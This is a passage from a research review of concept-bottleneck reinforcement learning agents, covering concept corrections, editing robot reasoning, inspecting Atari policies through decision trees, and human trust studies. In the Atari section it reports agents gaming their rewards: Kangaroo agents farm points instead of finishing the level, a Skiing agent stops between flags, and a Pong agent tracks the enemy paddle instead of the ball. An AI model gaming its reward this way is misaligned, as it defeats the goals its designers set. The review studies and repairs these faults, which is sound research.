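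The order of corrections also makes the curves look too favorable. Ye and colleagues could rank the concepts only because they knew all the true values and could replay the task for each concept. A designer could do the same in a simulator before deployment, but someone supervising an agent in an unfamiliar setting would have to guess which concepts to correct first.

### Does a better concept list make corrections more useful?

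Raman and colleagues studied how corrections interact with the choice of concepts. They prove that if one list of concepts has a lower abstraction error than another, it earns at least as much reward when people correct the same share of each list, whatever that share is. The proof assumes that a lower abstraction error means a higher reward when every concept value is accurate, and that a list which beats another at one level of accuracy also beats it at any lower level. The second assumption fits poorly with their odd results in Pong, where the concepts chosen by their DRS algorithm did better against other lists when the values were predicted than when they were true.

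The experiment used weakened agents in MiniGrid, Pong and Boxing. Their concept predictors trained for one pass through the data instead of 25, and their policies also had less training. Agents in CartPole were not weakened. Half of each agent's concepts, picked at random, were then made perfectly accurate.

After these corrections, agents using DRS's concepts earned more reward than agents using concepts from the best alternative selection method, by 40 percent in CartPole, 87 percent in MiniGrid, 4 percent in Pong and 0.5 percent in Boxing. These percentages compare different concept lists after correction, so they do not measure how much the corrections helped. Raman and colleagues report that effect only for CartPole, where correcting half the concepts raised the DRS agent's reward by 7 percent and correcting three quarters raised it by 30 percent.

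DRS was already at least 58 percent ahead in CartPole before any concepts were corrected. If both comparisons used the same agents and the lead was exactly 58 percent, the best alternative gained about 21 percent when half its concepts were corrected, three times as much as DRS. With three quarters corrected, it gained about 19 percent, less than DRS. So DRS clearly picked a better list of concepts for CartPole, but the evidence that correction helps its list more is mixed.

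DRS-log, the variant that allows for prediction errors, can do worse than plain DRS after a person corrects concepts, because it chooses concepts based on each predictor's accuracy before correction. It may include two concepts that distinguish the same states, in case one is predicted wrongly. If a person then corrects one of them, the other is redundant, and plain DRS might have used its place for a concept that distinguishes different states. DRS-log may also reject an important concept because its predictor is poor, even though a person could have supplied the correct value.

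If a designer knew in advance which concepts people would correct, they could tell DRS-log to treat those concepts as perfectly accurate. This was not possible in the experiment, because the concepts to correct were chosen at random.

### Robots that needed the right positions

Among these studies, correction helped most in the tag game of Zabounidis and colleagues. It made little difference in simulation, but on real robots the strict concept policy won 19 of 20 games when a program corrected every concept at every step, compared with 5 of 20 without correction.

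This suggests that the move from simulation to real robots had mostly damaged the concept predictor, and that the action head still worked once it received the right values. The "soft" policy, which also uses unnamed features, went from two wins to none. Its concepts did not include the opponents' positions and orientations, so the program could not correct that information.

Zabounidis and colleagues then corrected only some concepts in the strict policy. The table shows the share of two-a-side games it won.

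| Concepts corrected | Simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Range, strategy and target | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Orientation and position | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| All except strategy | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Correcting more concepts did not always help. On the robots, the team won 16 of 20 games when the program corrected only orientation and position, and 12 when it also corrected range and target. Zabounidis and colleagues found that the extra corrections increased the error in the predicted strategy, which the program was not correcting. A correction can do this by changing how the agent moves and therefore what it observes next. The researchers also noticed more collisions when only orientation and position were corrected, which made opponents easier to tag. But the four-game difference could also be chance, as could the small drops in simulation.

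Another set of tests forced a concept to a fixed value, whether or not that value was true. Setting the strategy to "left" or "right" made the defenders move to that side, and setting the range concept to "close enough to tag" made them try to tag much more often. Forcing both defenders to pursue the same target lowered their win rate. These tests are more informative than the cluster swaps in *Prism*, which showed only that the chosen move often changed, because here the behaviour changed in the way the concept's name suggests.

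### Choosing which concept to ask about

If people can check only a few concepts, an agent needs a way to choose its questions. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, developed a method for image classifiers called Cooperative Prediction, or CooP. It gives every concept a score:

score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

Uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when the predictor considers all values equally likely. Cost is whatever it takes to get the answer. Influence measures how far the answer would be expected to change the model's confidence in its current prediction *k*:

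influence = | Σᵥ p(v) P(k | concept = v) − P(k | current values) |

Here p(v) is the predicted probability that the concept has the value v. CooP obtains the true value of the concept with the highest score, inserts it in place of the prediction, recalculates the scores and repeats until it reaches its budget. Chauhan and colleagues tune the weights α, β and γ on a separate set of labelled examples.

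The same calculation would work for a DoorKey decision. Suppose *g* gives "door open" a probability of 0.6 and passes on the hard value "true", so *f* steps forward with probability 0.90. If the value were false, *f* would step forward with probability 0.05. The expected probability after asking is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56, which is 0.34 below the current 0.90, so the influence is 0.34. Now suppose "can move up" is equally uncertain, but changing it would lower the probability of stepping forward only to 0.88. Its influence is 0.008. If both questions cost the same, CooP would ask about the door.

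With soft concepts, the influence formula can underestimate a concept's importance because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose *f* receives a probability of 0.5 that the door is open and steps forward half the time, but would step forward with probability 0.95 if the door were known to be open and 0.05 if it were known to be closed. The average is still 0.5, so the influence is zero, even though knowing whether the door is open would largely settle the decision. The uncertainty term partly compensates, since uncertainty is highest at a probability of 0.5.

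Chauhan and colleagues tested CooP on the bird photographs, knee x-rays and a set of chest x-rays. For the chest x-rays, they consulted domain experts and set labelling costs of 1, 3 and 10 for easy, moderately difficult and very difficult concepts. CooP improved predictions more than asking questions in the same fixed order for every image. The abstract puts this advantage at 5 to 10 percent after five questions, but the results section puts it at 20 to 25 percent. On the bird photographs, choosing questions by uncertainty alone or influence alone also beat the fixed order, and combining the two did better still.

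An agent would need a different measure of influence, because CooP considers only the current prediction. The same wrong step may waste a moment beside a door but end the attempt beside a moving ball. The agent could estimate how much each answer would improve the action value, Q(s, a), of the chosen action. It would also have to decide whether to use a question now or save it for later in the episode. None of the three control studies above tested such a method. Ye and colleagues suggest a related idea for labelling, in which a classifier passes a state to a person when an automatic label is likely to be wrong.

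### Could a person do the correcting?

A program supplied the corrections in all three control studies, and CooP's answers came from existing labels, although researchers often present corrections as a form of human control. These experiments show what would happen if a corrector were always right, answered immediately and never got tired.

Speed is the most obvious obstacle. CartPole simulates 50 steps per second, so a full 500-step episode lasts ten seconds and contains 2,000 concept values, too many for anyone to check as the pole moves. Slower tasks are more promising. In the insulin-dosing simulation of Raman and colleagues, each step represents five minutes, long enough for a nurse to look at a few numbers. But the predictor made no errors in that simulation, so no concepts needed correcting.

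People could also focus on correcting concepts that change slowly. In the tag game, the attackers' strategy and a defender's target seldom change, so one correction could stay in place for many steps. But correcting range, strategy and target did not help the real robots, which won four games instead of five. They needed correct positions and orientations, which change continuously and only a machine could supply in time.

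A program could supply those values. The robots got their positions from a motion-capture system, and the relative positions of opponents can be calculated from the same data with simple geometry. A designer could replace the faulty concept predictor with that calculation. The robots would play better, but they would just have a better sensor, and no person would be controlling them.

Correctors also make mistakes, although the intervention experiment of Raman and colleagues assumes that a corrected concept is always right. In DoorKey, for example, GPT-4o made far more errors than LICORICE's predictor, so letting it overwrite every prediction would make the concepts much less accurate. A corrector has to be more accurate than the predictor on the values it changes, which is another reason to ask it only about doubtful ones.

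Correcting a concept value can lead to a worse action if the action head has learned to compensate for the predictor's errors. Chauhan and colleagues found that using true concept values sometimes reduced accuracy, which they attribute partly to concepts that were rare in the training data. Leakage causes a similar problem, because correcting a value also erases any extra information it carried.

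These problems need not be severe. The strict tag policy trained on its own predictions, yet it won 19 of 20 games on the robots when given true values. Chauhan and colleagues found broadly similar results whether the final classifier had trained on true concepts or jointly with the concept predictor. Designers can prepare a model for corrections by inserting true values at random during training, so that it learns to use both true and predicted values. IntCEM, the embedding model for bird photographs, simulates corrections during training. This would be easy for a concept policy trained in a simulator, which can provide the true values at every step. The action head would then be less likely to rely on errors or hidden information that a correction might remove at any moment.

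### Editing a robot's reasoning text

People can also intervene in some robot policies by editing text. These policies write a short explanation of their next action, then choose their movements based on that explanation, the camera image and the instruction. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing this text in DeepThinkVLA, their policy for controlling a simulated robot arm. All ten tabletop tasks used the same scene, so only language could tell the robot which task to do.

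With the correct instruction and its own reasoning, the robot succeeded in 97.3 percent of attempts. When Trinh and colleagues replaced the object names in the instruction with wrong ones, success fell to 11.5 percent. They then kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning that the policy would have written for the correct one, and success rose to 59.3 percent. The inserted reasoning therefore affected the robot's actions, but the wrong instruction still did too, and the robot regained only a little over half of the lost success. In a strict concept policy, the action head receives only the concepts, so the instruction cannot directly counteract an edited concept.

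Edits can also do harm. When the instruction was correct but the reasoning named the wrong objects, success fell to 76.5 percent. Anyone who can edit the reasoning text can misdirect the robot, and the forced strategies in the tag game show that editing concepts can misdirect an agent too.

Reasoning text may be more practical for people to correct, because one sentence can cover many movements. Trinh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zawalski and colleagues, who used human feedback to rewrite a robot's reasoning once per attempt. Success on the hardest tasks rose from 32 to 80 percent.

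## Inspecting and repairing a policy through its concepts

To repair an agent permanently instead of correcting it step by step, its developers have to find out what it relies on and then retrain it. Delfosse and colleagues designed their Atari agents, Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), with this in mind. The agents helped them discover a previously unreported fault in agents that play Pong.

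### From objects to a rule

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past the other. A SCoBot chooses its move in four stages.

1. A detector lists the objects in the latest frames, such as the ball and the two paddles.
2. Each object gets a set of properties: its class, current and previous position, height, width, colour and orientation.
3. Fixed functions turn the properties into relations, such as the distance between two objects along each axis, or an object's velocity. People write these functions in advance, so this stage has no weights to train.
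4. The action head picks a move. During training it is a neural network with two layers of 64 units, which learns with PPO. An algorithm called VIPER then copies the network's choices into a decision tree.

A decision tree compares one value with a threshold at each branch. In one state of the Atari skiing game, the agent steered right because its horizontal distance to the left flag was more than 15 pixels. A reader can follow that path through the tree and judge whether it makes sense.

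The detector in these experiments was not a vision model. A program called OCAtari read the objects from the game's memory almost without error.

### Scores in nine Atari games

Delfosse and colleagues trained each agent on 20 million frames, with three random seeds. For the "guided" agents, they shortened the concept list by hand and, in some games, added an extra reward. The table gives average scores in each game's own points.

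| Game | Random play | Human | Unconstrained | Concepts, unguided | Concepts, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 102 | 107 | 137 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 3,035 | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 20,182 | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
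| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,336 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Tennis | −23.8 | −8.3 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

They conclude that SCoBots performed at least on par with unconstrained agents in every game. That is nearly true of the unguided agents, which fell behind only in Freeway, by less than a point. But the guided agents did much worse than the unconstrained ones in Boxing, the only game in which the shortened list had no previous positions, speeds or velocities. Without these, the agent could not tell how its opponent was moving, so the people who pruned the list may have removed information it needed.

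The unconstrained agents were also weak baselines in some games. The same kind of network scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo on an older version of the Atari environment. The newer version, used for all the agents in the table, repeats the previous action a quarter of the time whatever the agent chooses. Delfosse and colleagues did not run SCoBots on the older version. The SCoBots also received exact positions from the game's memory, while the unconstrained agents had to find the objects in the pixels. The scores show that concepts are enough for good play in these games, but they do not isolate the bottleneck's effect on performance.

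To imitate a real detector, Delfosse and colleagues added a 5 percent chance of misdetecting an object and random position errors with a standard deviation of three pixels. Only the Kangaroo scores fell noticeably. This is a good result, because a velocity calculated from two such positions has an error of about 4.2 pixels per step. However, they tested noise only with neural action heads, not with trees. The errors were also random, whereas a real detector repeats its mistakes. Delfosse and colleagues note that in earlier work, replacing OCAtari with a learned detector after training lowered performance.

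### The Pong agent that ignored the ball

The decision tree of an unguided Pong agent based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the enemy paddle follows the ball with only a slight delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded the positions of the enemy paddle and the ball during 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996. An agent that lines up with the enemy paddle is therefore almost always lined up with the ball.

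Unconstrained agents had the same fault, but the usual way of inspecting them had not revealed it. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, marked the ball and both paddles, so the agents appeared to play for sensible reasons. When Delfosse and colleagues made the enemy paddle invisible but left it in play, both kinds of agent dropped to about the level of random play.

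Hiding the enemy's paddle might confuse an image network whatever it relies on, because the resulting image is unfamiliar. Another version of the game avoids this problem by keeping the enemy visible but stopping it after each return. Delfosse and colleagues argue that the results from the two versions cast doubt on importance maps as explanations.

A list of concept values would not have exposed the fault either. It would have given the ball's correct position at every step, so a reader could easily have assumed that the agent was using it. The tree was more informative because it showed which values the decision depended on.

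To repair the agent, Delfosse and colleagues removed the enemy from its list of objects and trained again. The new agents scored 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, against 17.2 before, so they did not need to know where their opponent was. They also played well with the enemy hidden, which was inevitable because hiding it no longer changed their inputs. The concepts and the tree helped most with finding the fault, since a developer who already knew about it could have repaired an unconstrained agent in much the same way, by erasing the enemy paddle from its images.

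Another repair was to reward the agent for keeping its paddle level with the ball. Agents trained this way did not rely on the enemy either, and they scored their first points sooner. To beat the enemy, a player usually has to hit the ball with the outer three pixels at either end of the paddle, which sends it off at a steep angle. The paddle can be in about 156 vertical positions, and the enemy still returns about 22 percent of these shots. A random player's chance of winning a point is therefore about

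6/156 × 0.78 ≈ 0.03

That means about 33 attempts of 60 steps each, or 2,000 steps per point. Delfosse and colleagues measured 2,230 steps. With the extra reward, an agent at the start of training made a winning shot about every 820 steps.

### Building rewards from concepts

Extra rewards also helped in games where the original reward encouraged the wrong behavior. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Unconstrained agents and unguided SCoBots collected points without finishing the level. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for climbing and for moving along each floor towards the next climb. The guided agents then reached a level-completion score of 100 percent.

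The game Skiing penalises the player for every second on the slope but rewards passing between pairs of flags only at the end, which makes it hard to link the reward to particular moves. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the player's horizontal distance to the next two flags, but the agent learned to stop between the flags. When they also rewarded downhill speed, the agent's score rose to −6,530, about 83 percent of the way from random play to human play. The concepts in the first reward were accurate and easy to understand, but the reward still produced behaviour its designers did not want.

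The researchers who built these agents also inspected and repaired them, and they knew the games well, so the results do not show that an outsider would have found the same faults.

### Testing whether agents cooperate

A team's reward alone does not show whether its agents are cooperating. Grupen tested for cooperation by replacing concept values with uninformative ones, such as zero, and measuring how much reward the team lost. If an agent uses information about its teammate, removing that information should lower the team's reward.

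Grupen used three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent tasks, and reports that the concept policies performed comparably to policies without concepts. In Collaborative Cooking, two agents make tomato soup and deliver it. One kitchen has a full set of ingredients and tools on each side, so the agents can share the work or each make soup alone. He trained ten policies and ran each for 100 episodes with five seeds. In one policy, one agent carried tomatoes to the pot while the other fetched dishes and delivered the soup. Replacing each agent's concepts about its teammate made the reward collapse. In another policy, the agents worked on opposite sides of the kitchen, and the same change had no effect.

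Replacing one concept at a time showed that the cooperating agents relied on the direction their teammate was facing. An unusual replacement value might itself have disrupted the action head, so Grupen compared directions the agents normally encountered with ones they did not, and got consistent results. When he trained new agents without this concept, they relied mainly on whether the teammate was holding soup. He takes this as a sign that their cooperation was brittle. The replacement test cannot separate the effect of the direction itself from the effect of other information that had leaked into its predicted value.

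Grupen also replaced each agent's concepts about itself. If the team did just as well, that agent was contributing nothing. The test identified an agent that never moved, and it gave an intermediate result when one agent did the work but had to share its space with the other.

Tests run during Capture the Flag training, just after the red team had found a winning strategy, showed that one red agent depended on concepts about itself, its home flag and the opposing attacker, which suggests it was defending. The other depended on concepts about both flags and every other player, which suggests it was attacking. Watching the agents play confirmed both roles.

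For larger groups, Grupen records how every replacement affects every agent, then uses a statistical method called the lasso to link replacements with similar effects. He illustrates this with an invented game. Two agents each earn 1 for choosing the correct one of two levers. If both succeed, Agent 1 can earn another 1 by choosing the correct one of two doors. With all its information, Agent 1 earns 2. If it has to guess the door, it earns 1.5 on average. It also averages 1.5 if Agent 2 has to guess its lever, because half the time the game ends before Agent 1 reaches the doors. The method links the two concepts, and here the link reflects a real dependency.

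In Clean Up, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. When Grupen replaced concepts, Agents 1 and 2 gained and lost reward together, as if they were cooperating. The method found no link between them, but it did link two of Agent 1's concepts, the nearest pollution and the direction Agent 4 was facing. Agent 4 regularly left the orchard to clean the river, and Agent 1 then ate the apples that grew where Agent 4 had been. Replacing either concept disrupted this routine, and Agent 1 ran into Agent 2.

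A link means only that two replacements had similar effects, which unrelated concepts could produce by coincidence. The method is best for suggesting explanations to check by watching the agents, as Grupen did.

### How much a person can read

The twelve DoorKey concepts fit in a small table, but an action head can have far more inputs. If every possible concept value becomes a separate yes-or-no input, the concepts that Ye and colleagues used for LICORICE give 1,480 inputs in Boxing and 1,848 in Pong. A person can still read the list of concepts in Boxing, because there are only eight and all are screen coordinates. The action head would be harder to inspect. If its first layer had 64 units, as in DoorKey, that layer alone would contain 94,720 weights. Each coordinate value would have its own weights, so a person who knew how the agent reacts to an opponent at position 80 could not be sure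 how it reacts to one at position 81.

Long lists of separate concepts are also hard to read. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which participants preferred to see 32 concepts or fewer.

A decision tree makes a single choice easy to trace, because each path through it is an if-then rule. Understanding the whole policy requires reading every rule, and a tree that tests ten values before each choice can contain 1,024 rules. Delfosse and colleagues are considering shallower trees for future work.

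Trees also depend more on the concept list than neural networks do. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, leaving only the properties of single objects, agents with trees did worse in six of the nine games, while agents with neural action heads did significantly worse only in Seaquest. A network can subtract one position from another internally, but a tree tests one value at a time, so it needs roughly one rule for each possible paddle height to decide whether the ball is above the paddle. If the list includes the vertical distance between them, a single test is enough.

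Adding relations makes the rules simpler but the list of concepts longer. Ten objects form 45 pairs, and each pair can have several relations. This is one reason to prune the list, and pruning also shortens training. Unguided SCoBots took about 25 hours to train on Seaquest and 21 on Kangaroo, while guided ones took nine and six. Some information does not fit into objects and relations. Delfosse and colleagues give the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent has to find its way through a maze.

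A tree explains an agent's behaviour reliably only if the tree itself chooses the actions. If the neural network still chooses them and the tree only approximates the network, people may read a rule that the agent does not follow.

### What explanations taught people

The following studies tested several kinds of explanation on people, but none used a strict concept policy trained by reinforcement learning. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) explained the moves of an ordinary agent trained with MuZero, a method that plans ahead with a learned model. A separate network matched each move to a prepared sentence, for example that a Connect 4 move takes the centre and makes three in a row. Participants played three scored games, watched the agent's moves with or without explanations, and then played three more. The researchers compared participants' average reward per move before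 and after watching.

A Connect 4 study divided 75 people into five groups. People who received the concept explanations improved more than those who received no information, only the move, or the move with its estimated value. They improved about as much as a group that received error-free explanations, even though the network chose the wrong sentence for their explanations 13.9 percent of the time.

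The 105 participants in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, did not benefit from full explanations at every step. They improved significantly only when the explanations both left out less urgent concepts and combined repetitive steps. Someone supervising a fast-moving concept policy would probably need similarly shortened explanations.

These results show that concept explanations can teach people to play better, which is different from helping them understand the agent. The Connect 4 score may also favour the explanations, because it came from a reward function with a value for each concept, such as making three in a row. People who had read about those concepts knew what earned points. Das and colleagues also define a concept as more than a fact about the state. It must relate to the goal by itself, so a knight's position on a chessboard does not count, and neither would most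 of the concepts in a DoorKey or Pong bottleneck.

Understanding is easier to judge by testing what people can infer. *ReShap* (2026) shows participants a state of an Atari game and a readable policy, then has them infer which action the agent would take. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a 70-person randomised trial of whether explanations help people identify why an agent failed. A similar test for the faulty Pong agent could show participants either its concept values alone or the values with the tree, then ask them to predict what it would do if the enemy paddle stopped moving.

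People's own ratings are weaker evidence. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants who saw diagrams of the causes behind agents' actions gave average ratings of 4.63 for how well the explanations helped them understand the agents and 4.38 for their confidence that the agents would act accordingly. These ratings do not measure whether the participants were right. People's ratings can also differ from how well they understand. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants answered questions about teamwork better with a new kind of policy summary, but showed only a limited preference for it in their ratings.

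### Trust in wrong decisions

A readable list of concepts may make an agent look more reliable than it is. In the closest test, Furby and colleagues gave people advice from real concept bottleneck models. The models learned from labelled images, not reward, but one advised on moves in Blackjack, a card game in which players try to get close to 21 without going over. Its concepts included the dealer's first card and the total of the player's cards.

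The 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, each played 14 games with advice. Half were advised by an accurate model, which chose the best move 99 percent of the time on test images, and half by one that did so 81 percent of the time. Some participants could also change the concept values with sliders, which updated the suggested move. The table gives the share of participants' own moves that were correct.

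| What participants had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concept values | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, values and sliders they did not use | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Move, values and sliders they used | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Seeing the concept values made people more accurate, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.042. It also made them agree with the model more often, including when the model was the inaccurate one. Using the sliders did not significantly improve accuracy. These differences are uncertain because each of the eight groups had only about 13 people, and only 23 of the 52 people who had sliders used them.

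People also used the sliders differently from the programs that corrected concepts in control experiments. In about two-thirds of their changes, they were exploring how the model would respond rather than clearly correcting a concept. Their changes usually made the concept values more accurate, except with the accurate Blackjack model, but mostly did not improve the models' final answers.

In a second experiment, 12 dermatology practitioners each judged ten skin images using a model that was correct on about 70 percent of them. They agreed with the model on 81.8 percent of the images where they left the concepts alone, and with its first answer on 65.6 percent of those where they changed concepts. Furby and colleagues conclude that practitioners who did not intervene trusted the model too much, and that intervening helped the others adjust their trust. But the lower agreement may instead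 reflect people changing concepts when they already doubted an answer. Diagnoses were about equally accurate with intervention (78.6 percent) and without it (78.0 percent).

Explanations do not always increase trust. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that, after controlling for plan correctness, explanations did not raise people's trust in a planning system, though the study did not use concepts.

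Agreement is also an imperfect measure of trust. The Blackjack players agreed with the model 86.7 percent of the time when they changed concepts and 77.1 percent when they did not, which Furby and colleagues interpret as a sign of over-trust. However, the higher figure counts agreement with any suggestion the model made, before or after the changes. Players agreed with its first suggestion only 76.7 percent of the time. Some may have moved the sliders until the model suggested the move they already wanted.
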